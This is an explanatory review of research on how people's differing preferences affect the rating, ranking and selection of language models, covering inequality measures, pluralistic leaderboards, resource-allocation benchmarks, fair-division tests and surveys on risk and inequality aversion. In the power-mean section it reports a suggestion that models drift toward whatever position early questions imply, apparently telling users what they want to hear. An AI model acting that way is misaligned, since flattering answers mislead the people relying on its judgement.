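People rate the same answer very differently, but not necessarily because of their values. Many of the 40 cases were greetings. Eight people said hello and got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", which they rated anywhere from 21 to 100. A moral disagreement seems unlikely there. Some people may mark more harshly or expect more of a greeting. Among the few cases with more at stake, three people asked whether God exists and got the one-word answer "yes", which they scored 71, 17 and 17. Those scores might reflect their beliefs, or how they feel about one-word answers.

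Harsh marking probably doesn't explain the overall results. Adjusting for each person's use of the scale barely changed the ranking of the models, and the choice measure, which doesn't depend on the scale, gave similar results for the panels. Length, formatting and stock phrases together accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in scores, although refusals scored about 9 points lower and answers with a numbered or bulleted list scored about 7 points higher.

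The cause of the difference between groups doesn't change the harm to people who have to use the chosen model. If a panel of men picks a model that is good at men's questions, women still get a worse model. But the cause does affect the remedy. If the groups want different answers to the same question, the hospital needs more kinds of people on its panel. If they ask different questions, one doctor could in principle choose the model, as long as that doctor saw cases from every kind of patient.

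### Measuring who is served badly

The researchers found the White panels' results only because they checked that group separately. A developer can't check every possible group in advance. In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose measuring inequality across individuals instead. They calculate how accurately a preference model, such as the reward model in RLHF, predicts each person's choices, then measure inequality in those accuracies as an economist would measure inequality in incomes.

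Their measures include the Gini coefficient and the plain gap between the best-served and worst-served person. The *Kuznets ratio* divides the total for the best-served fifth of people by the total for the worst-served fifth. The *Atkinson index* has a setting for how much the bottom of the distribution counts. At its most extreme setting, it becomes

A = 1 − (lowest accuracy / mean accuracy)

An invented example with two reward models and five people shows why one measure isn't enough.

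| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each person (%) | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 30 |
| Mean | 70 | 70 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Largest gap | 40 | 50 |
| Kuznets ratio | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Atkinson index, extreme setting | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The two models have the same mean and the same Gini coefficient, although model Q is wrong about one person most of the time. The other three measures reflect this difference.

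PickScore, a model that predicts which of two generated images a person will prefer, showed a similar pattern. Among users whose earlier choices were in its training data, its Gini coefficient was only 0.14, but the Kuznets ratio was 8.1 and the extreme Atkinson index was 1, which means that PickScore was wrong on every comparison for at least one user. Much of this was due to chance, since a user with two test comparisons can easily score zero. When Gowaikar and colleagues kept only users with more than 20 test comparisons, the Kuznets ratio fell to 2.4.

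Real differences between people seem to remain. Among those users, average accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18 points between people. If each comparison were an independent draw, 20 comparisons per person would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points by chance. Subtracting the chance variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 15 points. Developers who report such measures should make this correction, because otherwise people who gave little feedback will seem badly served as a result of chance.

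A useless model can also achieve this kind of equality easily. In a test with 22 people in Montreal who compared street scenes, accuracy differed by only about 7 points between the best-served and worst-served person, but average accuracy was little more than 50 per cent. In a test on joke ratings, one way of rescaling people's scores cut the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10, which Gowaikar and colleagues count as a gain in fairness. But the average error more than tripled, from 0.27 to 0.89, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served person nearly tripled. Part of the increase in error may come from the change of scale, but people whose tastes the model now predicts less well gain little from the lower Gini.

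Another problem with the joke test is that it applied the measures to errors, where a low number is good. The extreme Atkinson index is meant to reflect how the worst-served person fares, but it depends on the lowest value, which here belongs to the best-served person. Measuring accuracy, or some other benefit, avoids this reversal.

All three tests used images, street scenes or jokes, and none used a chat model. They also address only the predictive claim. The social welfare leaderboard in the next section tests what people receive. Researchers could still apply the measures to chat data if the dataset records who gave each rating. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that many well-known datasets don't record this, but PRISM does.

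### What a single ranking hides

Most people who choose a chat model look at a public ranking, such as the one on LMArena (now called Arena), a website where visitors type a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives every language model one score. The voters therefore decide the ranking for everyone who consults it. Different voters and prompts can produce a different ranking. Among the models that both sources covered, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in LMArena's data.

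Recruiting better voters wouldn't fix every problem, because votes can conceal a large minority no matter how many the site collects. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show this in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* with an example of six models, a to f, and two populations.

| Population | Share of people | Order of preference, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | a b c d e f |
| Divided | 40% | f e d c b a |
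| Mixed | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In the divided population, a beats b by 60 to 40, b beats c by 60 to 40, and so on for every pair. The mixed population produces the same results, so a ranking based on them must be the same for both populations. The Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f.

Suppose each person tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the mixed population, everyone finds their favourite, because it is always a, b or c. In the divided population, the top three are the models that 40 per cent of people like least, and those people's favourite, f, is in last place. Model f is also last in the mixed population, but everyone there ranks it fourth.

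The two populations can be distinguished by how each person's votes are related. In the divided population, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, while in the mixed population only half of them do. A site could detect this difference by asking each visitor for both comparisons and keeping the answers linked. This is consistent with Halpern and colleagues' result that two comparisons per person can reveal information that one can't.

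Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking to satisfy *local stability*. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model x outside them,

share of people who prefer x to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

In the divided population, 40 per cent of people prefer f to a, b and c. The limit for the top three is one third, so the Bradley–Terry ranking fails. Moving f up to second place fixes this, because the top two then contain everyone's favourite.

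Their method builds such a ranking in rounds. Each round adds models that suit many of the people who are still poorly served, then sets aside the people who are now satisfied. The site has to ask each visitor to make several comparisons, the number roughly proportional to k, and choose later questions based on earlier answers. LMArena didn't collect its existing votes that way.

The researchers therefore tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences clustered around the model ranking for each category of prompt. They used the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest categories in LMArena's data. The Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four or five models when users within a category were fairly alike, but the new rankings never broke it. The proof for rankings doesn't guarantee this result, because it allows a minority of up to about 64/k to be left out, and with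 only 20 models that limit is larger than the whole population. The simulation also treats a category of prompt as if it were a type of person, so its results reflect differences between tasks more than differences in values.

Local stability protects a group only if the group is large enough for the length of the list. A top ten can satisfy the rule even if it contains nothing that a group making up 8 per cent of the population likes. If the list has just one place, the limit is 100 per cent, so any choice passes. The rule therefore helps people who can pick from a shortlist, but not people who must all use the same winner.

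### A few models in place of one

If no single model suits everyone, an organisation could offer several. In the first section's example of four people and three models, the best single model, Y, had an average rating of 6. If everyone could choose between X and Y, the average would rise to 7.25, and adding Z would raise it only to 7.75. The choice of pair also matters for the worst-off. With X and Y, person 4 would have no model they rated above 3. Offering Y and Z instead would lower the average to 6.75 but give everyone a model they rated at least 5.

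Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such a *portfolio* in about 89,000 decisive votes from Arena, which compare 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted a separate ranking to every language, language family, type of task and combination of these with at least 50 votes, which gave 389 rankings including the global one. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winner a high enough probability of winning. They first picked the ranking that covered the most votes, then repeatedly added the one that covered the most remaining votes.

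Five rankings covered more than 96 per cent of votes, while the global ranking covered 21 per cent at the same threshold. In a related calculation, a portfolio of six language models covered twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking combines several groups with coherent but conflicting opinions, and that language is the main factor dividing them.

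The 96 per cent coverage can't show that the voters fall into five groups, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, and nobody has to say in advance which one applies. If every voter chose between a and b by tossing a coin, one ranking that confidently puts a above b and another that confidently puts b above a would together cover every vote, even though nobody had a preference. Rankings fitted to as few as 50 votes are also likely to be overconfident, which makes high coverage easier to achieve.

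The figures for cancelled votes also need careful reading, because an ordinary, fairly clear majority can produce a high one. The paper's abstract gives the share of decisive votes that cancel out as nearly two thirds, and its introduction gives it as 72 per cent. If 64 per cent of people prefer one model to another, the 36 per cent who disagree offset an equal number on the other side, so 72 per cent of the votes cancel out.

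The evidence about language is stronger. Grouping votes by language separated the models much more sharply than grouping them by task or at random, which wouldn't happen if all the disagreement were noise. This doesn't show that speakers of different languages have different values, because a model that writes poor Hungarian will lose votes in Hungarian from people who want exactly what English speakers want. Arena's data also don't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues can't separate disagreement between people from one person's changing votes.

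A better test of a portfolio would fix the rule for matching people to models beforehand, for example by language, and then measure how satisfied new users are with the model they get. PRISM's identified raters would allow a small version of this test. Even a portfolio that passed would suit some uses better than others. Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms can each use a different model without affecting one another. The triage assistant has to put them all in one queue, so a patient who prefers another model's ordering can't move up unless someone else moves down.

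## Allocation tests: how models divide resources between people

A chatbot can satisfy every patient who consults it and still be unfit to manage a waiting list. Suppose ten patients separately ask whether they need to see a doctor today, and the chatbot tells all ten that they do. They may all rate the answer highly, but the doctor has time for only four. The ratings don't show this problem because each patient rates only their own answer.

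In an allocation test, a researcher asks a model to divide a scarce resource between several people, whose interests therefore conflict. The researcher describes each person, often with a number for how much they would gain from the resource. The researcher can then calculate what each person received, how unequal the division was and how much was wasted.

### A town with twelve residents

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 models each play the mayor of a small town who hands out jobs. The 12 residents are smaller language models, and the jobs are maths problems and factual questions. A resident earns a commission for every job, solved or not, and earns nothing without one.

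The mayor starts with a table of the residents' scores on standard tests. After each job, it receives the result and everyone's record so far. If the resident failed, the mayor can give the job to someone else. There are 63 runs of 50 jobs each, and Shi and colleagues grouped the jobs so that the same residents tend to do well throughout a run. The mayor therefore gets more done by relying on a few of them than by sharing the work evenly.

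The benchmark measures efficiency by *return on investment*, or ROI, the number of solved jobs divided by the computing cost of the residents' answers. It measures fairness by how evenly the mayor shared out the jobs, and multiplies the two:

score = (1 − Gini) × ROI

This resembles Sen's measure from the first section, but Sen's combines the mean and Gini coefficient of the same benefit. Here the Gini coefficient measures inequality in the residents' jobs, while ROI measures the town's return on its spending.

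The resulting ranking differs greatly from the one on Arena, the public chat leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first on Arena, came 13th and 19th here. GPT-5-High (GPT-5 with extended reasoning) fell from 2nd to 20th. The table shows these three models, three high scorers, and three simple rules that Shi and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Mayor | Arena rank | Benchmark rank | Score | Fairness (1 − Gini) | ROI |
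|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 1 | 30.1 | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 3 | 28.5 | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 30 | 4 | 28.1 | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 13 | 24.2 | 0.525 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 19 | 18.7 | 0.444 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5-High | 2 | 20 | 18.0 | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Rule: choose at random | – | – | 27.6 | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Rule: fewest jobs so far | – | – | 36.5 | 0.959 | 38.9 |
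| Rule: highest returns so far | – | – | 31.2 | 0.250 | 122.2 |

### How much depends on the formula

The chat leaders' drop in rank doesn't depend much on multiplying fairness by ROI. GPT-5-High came last of the 20 models on fairness and second to last on ROI, so any formula that rewards both would put it near the bottom. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 17th on fairness and 16th on ROI. Claude Opus 4.1's rank depends more on the formula, because it came 7th on fairness and 14th on ROI and would have moved up if fairness had more weight.

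The top of the table is much more sensitive to how fairness and ROI are combined. Kimi K2 ranked first on fairness but 15th on ROI, while Hunyuan-TurboS ranked first on ROI but 15th on fairness. DeepSeek-V3 led neither measure. The published scores don't equal each model's average fairness times its average ROI, probably because Shi and colleagues multiplied the two within each run and then averaged the results. Multiplying the averages would move Claude Sonnet 4 from fifth to first.

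Across the 20 models in Shi and colleagues' study, Arena score has a rank correlation of about −0.6 with ROI but only about −0.1 with fairness. The models that people liked best in conversation shared out the work about as evenly as the others, but ranked lower on allocation because they got less done for the money. These results seem to contradict the paper's claim that the top Arena models favour efficiency and cause severe inequality.

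One reason may be that they relied too much on the residents' test scores. In GPT-5-High's runs, the number of jobs a resident received correlated with its initial scores at 0.80, compared with 0.56 in DeepSeek-V3's runs. The table of test scores doesn't list costs, so a mayor who relies on it will tend to pick strong but expensive residents. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-High's choices also followed the residents' actual returns about as closely as DeepSeek-V3's did.

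The results for the simple rules show a weakness in the score. Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by ROI so that a mayor couldn't score well by completely sacrificing one for the other. Yet the rule that always favours the highest returns, with a fairness of 0.25, outscored every language model, as did the rule that gives each job to whoever has had the fewest. Choosing at random beat 15 of the 20 models. Halving fairness while doubling ROI leaves the score unchanged, and in this town a mayor who gives up on equality can triple the ROI. A hospital that thought no rise in output could justify leaving most patients untreated would need to set a minimum level of fairness, like the harm floors in the theory section.

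The same comparison casts doubt on the claim that most models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation. A committed utilitarian mayor could have reached an ROI of 122, but the best model reached 69.5. GPT-5-High was half as fair as random choice, and its ROI was only 31 per cent higher. Allocations this unequal, with so little gain in ROI, look more like poor management than a moral position.

It is also hard to call this an unprompted default, because the instructions tell the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and report the Gini coefficient after every job. The residents are small language models with no needs, so one that gets no maths problems loses nothing, whereas a patient who is passed over may get worse.

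### Short answers and social pressure

Shi and colleagues also limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing a resident. They report that when models "think less", they became more utilitarian, with less fairness and more efficiency. The detailed results support only the drop in fairness. Most of the models shared work less evenly when they had one sentence to explain their choice, and DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.42. But compared with unlimited answers, ROI rose for five models and fell for four. Hunyuan-TurboS became less fair and much less efficient, with its ROI falling from 69 to 47. The abstract of the conference version, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2026), no longer mentions length limits.

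Shi and colleagues tested persuasion by adding one of four messages to the instructions of ten models. Each message pushed the models towards equality.

| Message to the mayor | Average change in fairness | Average change in ROI |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a reward for equal shares | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Threatens a penalty for inequality | +0.08 | −6.3 |
| Cites evidence and social norms | +0.03 | −2.7 |
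| Presents fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.0 |

Models varied widely around these averages. Under threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its ROI fell from 72 to 53, while o3 barely changed. No message made any model share work as evenly as random choice would.

Shi and colleagues treat this as a sign that models are easy to manipulate. It could equally show that they follow instructions, since a mayor who hears that inequality carries a penalty has good reason to reduce it. The study didn't test messages that push towards inequality, or messages from a resident who wants more work. Tests of such messages would matter more to a hospital, which wants its assistant to follow hospital policy but not a pushy patient.

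### Finding a fair division and choosing one

In the simulated town, a mayor has to learn who is good at what, so a bad result can come from bad learning. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, removed that difficulty by telling the model exactly how much each person values each item. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, on ten small problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem and compared the answers with those of the questionnaire's human respondents.

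In one problem, three people must share three items and 5 units of money.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Value to person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Value to person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets item 1, person 2 gets item 2 and person 3 gets item 3, they receive 45, 40 and 45. Giving all the money to person 2 then brings everyone to 45. Among the human respondents, 55 per cent proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 of its 100 answers, Gemini in 2, and the other two models never did.

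Across the ten problems, people chose a division with the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off person 31 per cent of the time, compared with between 6.5 and 8.5 per cent for the models. The models more often maximised the total, which Llama did in 36 per cent of its answers and people did in 12 per cent. Claude met another standard of fairness more often than people did. Its divisions were *envy-free*, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share, in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for people.

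Part of the gap arises because the models, according to their explanations, handed out items one at a time to people who valued them highly. This method often gives a high total value and sometimes avoids envy, but it rarely produces an equal division, which requires comparing whole shares. The explanations also contained errors, such as comparing two numbers incorrectly.

When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of four or five ready-made divisions instead, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one in more than 60 per cent of its answers to each of five problems. Claude chose it in more than 70 per cent of its answers to four of the five. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it, and when every option was unequal they tended to choose the most unequal. So GPT-4o and Claude seem to favour equality but fail to work out an equal division themselves.

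The choice of an equal option isn't always admirable. One menu concerned two people and three items, and it included these options:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | Nobody envies the other |
| B | 35 | 35 | Perfect equality |
| C | 45 | 65 | The highest minimum |
| D | 80 | 40 | The highest total |

GPT-4o and Claude usually picked option B, even though it throws away an item and both people would be better off under A or C. Like the model that everyone rates at 1, B is equal but bad for everyone, though it is a milder case. Herreiner and Puppe's respondents never saw this problem, so it is unclear whether people would have made the same choice.

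### What changes a model's division

As with the kidney exemplars, putting someone's values in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model can act on them. Hosseini and Khanna tested whether models that can recognise an equal division would produce one if told to care about equality. They used *personas*, instructions that the model "cares" about a particular kind of fairness. With an equality persona, GPT-4o produced perfectly equal divisions about 17 per cent of the time across four problems, and no other model exceeded 9 per cent on any of them. Telling the models to care about the total worked far better. On the two-person problem above, all four maximised the total in at least 96 per cent of their answers.

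Showing the models how many human respondents had picked each option also had uneven effects, changing the favourite option of three models on two of the five problems. Adding explanations of which options were fair, and in what sense, pushed GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini towards maximin but Llama towards equality. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the models were reacting to words such as "maximin" and "equitable".

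Changes with no bearing on fairness could matter even more. On one problem with a fixed answer format, Gemini gave the same division 99 times out of 100. This division was envy-free and had both the highest minimum and the highest total. After the researchers shuffled the items, Gemini gave that division only 7 times. A hospital that tested its assistant with patients listed in only one order could easily mistake an effect of that order for a principle the assistant follows.

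Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. They generated random problems with 2 to 10 people and up to 30 items, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the items "fairly". Indivisible items often make an envy-free division impossible, so their main measure compares each person's share with each other person's share after removing the one item that most reduces the envy. If Ana values her own share at 30 and Bob's at 60 after that item is removed, the score for that pair is 50 per cent. The score for the whole division is the lowest score of any pair, capped at 100 per cent.

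| | Fairness to the worst pair | Share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

The last row shows a conventional algorithm that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's benefits. Compared with its allocations, the models' allocations had six to eight percentage points more total welfare but lost most of the fairness. The loss was worst when some people's values added up to much more than others', because maximising the total then requires giving nearly everything to the people with the largest values. This is the problem of scale from Harsanyi's theorem. Such an assistant would favour people who overstate their needs, such as a patient who describes every symptom as unbearable.

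The models treated the task in much the same way whether the items were heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams. They did better on real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, where each person's values add up to 1,000. Equal totals aren't the only reason, because the models also did better on the Spliddit problems than on random problems with equal totals.

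Defining the fairness criterion in the prompt helped somewhat, but fairness still declined as people's totals grew further apart. When Cookson and colleagues restated the criterion as a purely mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or sharing goods, GPT-4o's and Gemini's results held steady, while Claude still favoured the total. The researchers infer that the word "fairness" brings in ideas the model already has, which compete with the definition in the prompt. A hospital therefore has reason to write "no patient waits more than four hours" rather than "be fair about waiting times".

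These results may exaggerate the models' preference for the highest total. Cookson and colleagues told the models to give only the division, without reasoning. Maximising the total is easy without reasoning, because the model only has to give each item to whoever values it most and never has to compare whole shares. Hosseini and Khanna found that asking for a fixed format straight away pushed several models towards this item-by-item solution. Cookson and colleagues also ask whether a model that misses the highest total is choosing a fairer division or failing to find the one with the highest total.

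Both studies used 2024 models, and later models may divide items better. But a conventional algorithm already divides items reliably once people's values are known. A hospital could use a language model to turn patients' descriptions into numbers and then have the algorithm divide the resources, though the result would depend on the numbers being comparable between patients.

### The model as a recipient

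*Fair Like Us?*, published in September 2026, tests models as recipients of a share. Each problem describes four pirates who divide ten items, and the model plays one of them. Depending on the version, it says whether its share is acceptable or whether it would like to swap with another pirate. The researchers had answers from 150 people, who each judged ten divisions, and gave every model the same questions in the same order.

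The main models matched individual answers between 55 per cent (DeepSeek-R1) and 67 per cent (Phi-4-14B) of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, reached 61 per cent. More capable models did no better, and the match was closest where people agreed, mostly on shares that were plainly too small or very large (see the section on prompting). A triage assistant with the same pattern would be most reliable on clear cases, where the hospital least needs help.

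Much of the disagreement came from the models' higher standards. GPT-5.6-Terra was far stricter than people when asked whether a share was acceptable, saying yes 30 per cent of the time compared with 73 per cent for people. It was about as strict as people when asked whether to swap, keeping its share 26 per cent of the time compared with their 31 per cent. The reasoning of three other models suggests why wording matters. They tended to check whether they had received a quarter of the total value or whether they envied anyone when asked about acceptability, but mostly considered their own gain when asked about a swap.

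The models were also less generous than people. In a version that showed how much each pirate valued the shares, some people made swaps that left them worse off but helped the other pirate, which most models never did. But when a swap would help both sides, the models made it more than 80 per cent of the time and people less than half the time.

High standards can do harm when no perfect division exists. *Fair Like Us?* points out that a model negotiating for someone might reject a deal the person would gladly have accepted. It is odd that models were so strict as recipients when the planners in the other two studies tolerated so much envy. The models and tasks differ, but checking one share for envy is far easier than finding a division that leaves nobody envious. Together with the menu results, this suggests the planners' unequal divisions partly reflect a lack of skill.

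The researchers fine-tuned two models on the human answers to try to make them respond more like people. Phi-4-14B improved on the questions about acceptability, but only because it gave the most common human answer more often. It didn't get better at telling fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the questions about swaps fell by more than 40 per cent. The researchers blame the small dataset and don't rule out fine-tuning in general.

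### Measuring inequality aversion with a few questions

Most of these tests show which divisions a model produces, but they don't reduce its attitude to inequality to a number that a hospital could compare with its own policy. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, propose a way to estimate one. They assume that the decision-maker combines people's losses into a single score, where lower is better:

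M = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the loss to person or group i, and wᵢ is its known weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The unknown parameter p is the degree of inequality aversion. When p is 1, M is the average loss, so only the total matters. As p grows, large losses count for more. When p is infinite, M is the largest loss, which gives the maximin rule.

A single choice between two plans can show whether a decision-maker's p is above or below a particular value. Suppose two groups have equal weight. Plan A gives them losses of 1 and 7, and plan B gives them losses of 5 each. Plan A has the lower average loss, 4 against 5, but the plans tie when p is 2, because plan A then scores √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. A decision-maker who picks A therefore has a p below 2, and one who picks B has a p above 2. After a choice of B, the next test could compare losses of 0 and 8 with losses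 of 6.7 each, which tie when p is about 4.

Each answer rules out part of the remaining range, as in a higher-or-lower guessing game, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Becquey and colleagues needed about 10 questions on average, and never more than 25, to find a scoring rule within 0.0001 of the one the answers implied. Chandak and colleagues' study of physicians used more questions, 50 dilemmas, but Becquey and colleagues' method estimates only one number.

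The method assumes that the decision-maker has a stable p, which the models may not have. Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout on a disaster relief scenario, with 100 searches from each end of the range. All four models came out as roughly utilitarian when the search began at p = 1, but they tended to come out as more egalitarian when it began at infinity. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models stick to whatever position the first questions seem to imply, perhaps because they tend to tell users what they want to hear.

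Quick convergence doesn't rule this out, because this kind of search narrows to a single value whatever the answers are. Someone who answered every question by tossing a coin would also get a precise estimate of p. Searching from both ends is a simple check that exposed the problem here. A hospital could put the same questions to its doctor and its assistant, starting from each end, and compare their values of p only if each gave roughly the same result both times.

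## Surveys: what people want for themselves and for everyone

Becquey and colleagues' disaster relief questions are about losses to other people. A doctor who answers them consistently could still answer differently if one of the losses were their own. A hospital that wants its doctor's judgement could ask which treatment the doctor would choose as a patient, or which rule they would set for the whole town. Surveys suggest that many people answer these two kinds of question differently, so what a model learns from someone depends partly on which kind they were asked.

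### A life for oneself and a policy for everyone

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK both kinds of question, with quotas for age, sex and political party. Participants read about five imaginary people, from person A, who loves their job, family and sport, to person E, who is too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings of the imaginary people's life satisfaction, from A to E, were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10.

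Participants then faced a series of gambles. In the personal version, they imagined a medical decision. They could have a life like C's for certain, or take a chance on a life like B's at the risk of one like D's. In the social version, they imagined being a policymaker. One policy would give everyone C's life, while the other would give some people B's life and others D's. They were told that the policy would affect them too, but that they didn't yet know whether they would gain or lose. Each gamble began with a 1 in 2 risk of the worse outcome. If the participant refused, the risk fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million.

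The point where someone switches from refusing to accepting reveals their utilities. If a person is indifferent when the risk of the worse outcome is p, then

U(certain life) = p × U(worse life) + (1 − p) × U(better life)

Cooper and colleagues estimated p as the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the last risk a person refused and the first one they accepted. They linked four gambles, from death up to A's life, to draw a utility curve for each person. They also calculated λ, the utility lost by dropping to the worse life divided by the utility gained by rising to the better one, which equals (1 − p)/p. When λ is above 1 for equal steps in life satisfaction, the curve is *concave*, meaning it flattens towards the top.

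For the gamble between C's life and a mix of B's and D's, the median λ was 2.2 in the personal version and 6.1 in the social one. A hypothetical choice between three policies illustrates the effect of this difference. If a satisfaction of 4 has a utility of 0 and going from 6 to 8 adds 1, then a satisfaction of 6 has a utility of 2.2 on the personal curve and 6.1 on the social curve. The last two columns give each policy's average utility, which can be compared only within a column.

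| Policy | Average satisfaction | Personal curve | Social curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 6 | 6.0 | 2.20 | 6.10 |
| Half at 8, half at 4 | 6.0 | 1.60 | 3.55 |
| Four in five at 8, one in five at 4 | 7.2 | 2.56 | 5.68 |

The first two policies have the same average satisfaction, so a planner who looked only at the average would have no preference between them. The equal policy ranks higher on both curves, because a drop from 6 to 4 reduces utility by more than a rise from 6 to 8 increases it. The third policy has a higher average, but the two curves rank it differently. The median participant would accept its odds for their own life but not for the country. A model trained on the personal answers would therefore pick the third policy, and one trained on the social answers would pick the first.

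Excluding gambles that involved death, 79 per cent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent were averse to inequality in society. Cooper and colleagues say that 73 per cent were more averse to inequality than to risk, but that figure seems, from their results table, to include ties. Ties are likely because the risks come in large steps. The medians of 2.2 and 6.1 are only one step apart, because the median participant accepted a 1 in 5 risk personally but only a 1 in 10 risk for society. Everyone answered the main personal questions first, and in a medical setting, so the order or the setting could explain part of the gap.

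Any gap is a problem for the *veil of ignorance*, the philosophical idea behind the experiment. Under it, a policymaker who could end up in anyone's position faces much the same gamble as the patient and should give the same answer. A sum of personal utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, would also treat the two cases alike. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may take more care with other people's lives because they are unsure what those people would want. The two attitudes still correlated at 0.62, so someone's tolerance of personal risk is a fair indication of their tolerance of inequality.

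Aversion to inequality was almost unrelated to politics. Its correlation with a left–right scale was −0.05, and it didn't differ significantly between supporters of different parties. A sample of this size can rule out a strong link but not a weak one. Cooper and colleagues suspect that people don't fall back on their party's position when asked about life satisfaction, as they do when asked about money, which they say could make it simpler to design AI systems that reflect people's values. But participants still differed greatly. The middle half had social λ values between 1.8 and 13.7, and a panel balanced by party could easily contain too many people from one end of that range.

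The choice of question also changes how well off a country appears to be. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45. Using participants' average personal utilities, Cooper and colleagues calculated that the actual distribution of life satisfaction was as good as one in which everyone scored 6.99. With the social utilities, the figure was 6.53. These reductions may be too large, because people tend to treat tiny risks as bigger than they are. Correcting for this made the reductions smaller.

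### The car people approve of and the car they want

Unlike Cooper and colleagues' policymakers, who didn't know where they would end up, people who buy a car know they will be riding in it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reports six online studies about self-driving cars that may have to sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people. Participants approved of cars that would do so and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred cars that protect their passengers at all costs.

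In an earlier version of the paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise deaths). They favoured minimising deaths but expected real cars to do less of it than they should. The same participants preferred the protective car for themselves, so the conflict doesn't come from comparing different samples.

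A simple example shows why both answers make sense. Suppose everyone in a town drives and walks equally often, and each car has the same small chance of having to choose between saving its one passenger and saving ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, each such accident kills ten people. If every car minimises deaths, each kills one, so everyone's risk is a tenth as large. But whatever the other cars do, each owner is a little safer in a car that protects its passenger, though it puts pedestrians at greater risk. If all the owners therefore choose protective cars, everyone is less safe than if all the cars minimised deaths.

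Participants also opposed laws requiring cars to minimise deaths, and said they would be less willing to buy a car under such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Whether everyone's car should follow the same rule is a separate question from what buyers want.

Later work mostly supports the basic finding. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* cites a study by Liu and Liu in which people were more inclined to use cars that protect their passengers and would pay more for them. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* likewise predicts that people's preferences for their own cars will be more self-serving than those they advocate for cars in general.

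The size of the conflict may depend on which questions a survey asks. A commentary on the 2016 paper, also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the key questions asked people only about buying a car for themselves. It proposes asking each person how willing they would be to buy each kind of car, and how willing they would be for others to buy it. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns more generally against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, because they may not reflect what happens in real situations.

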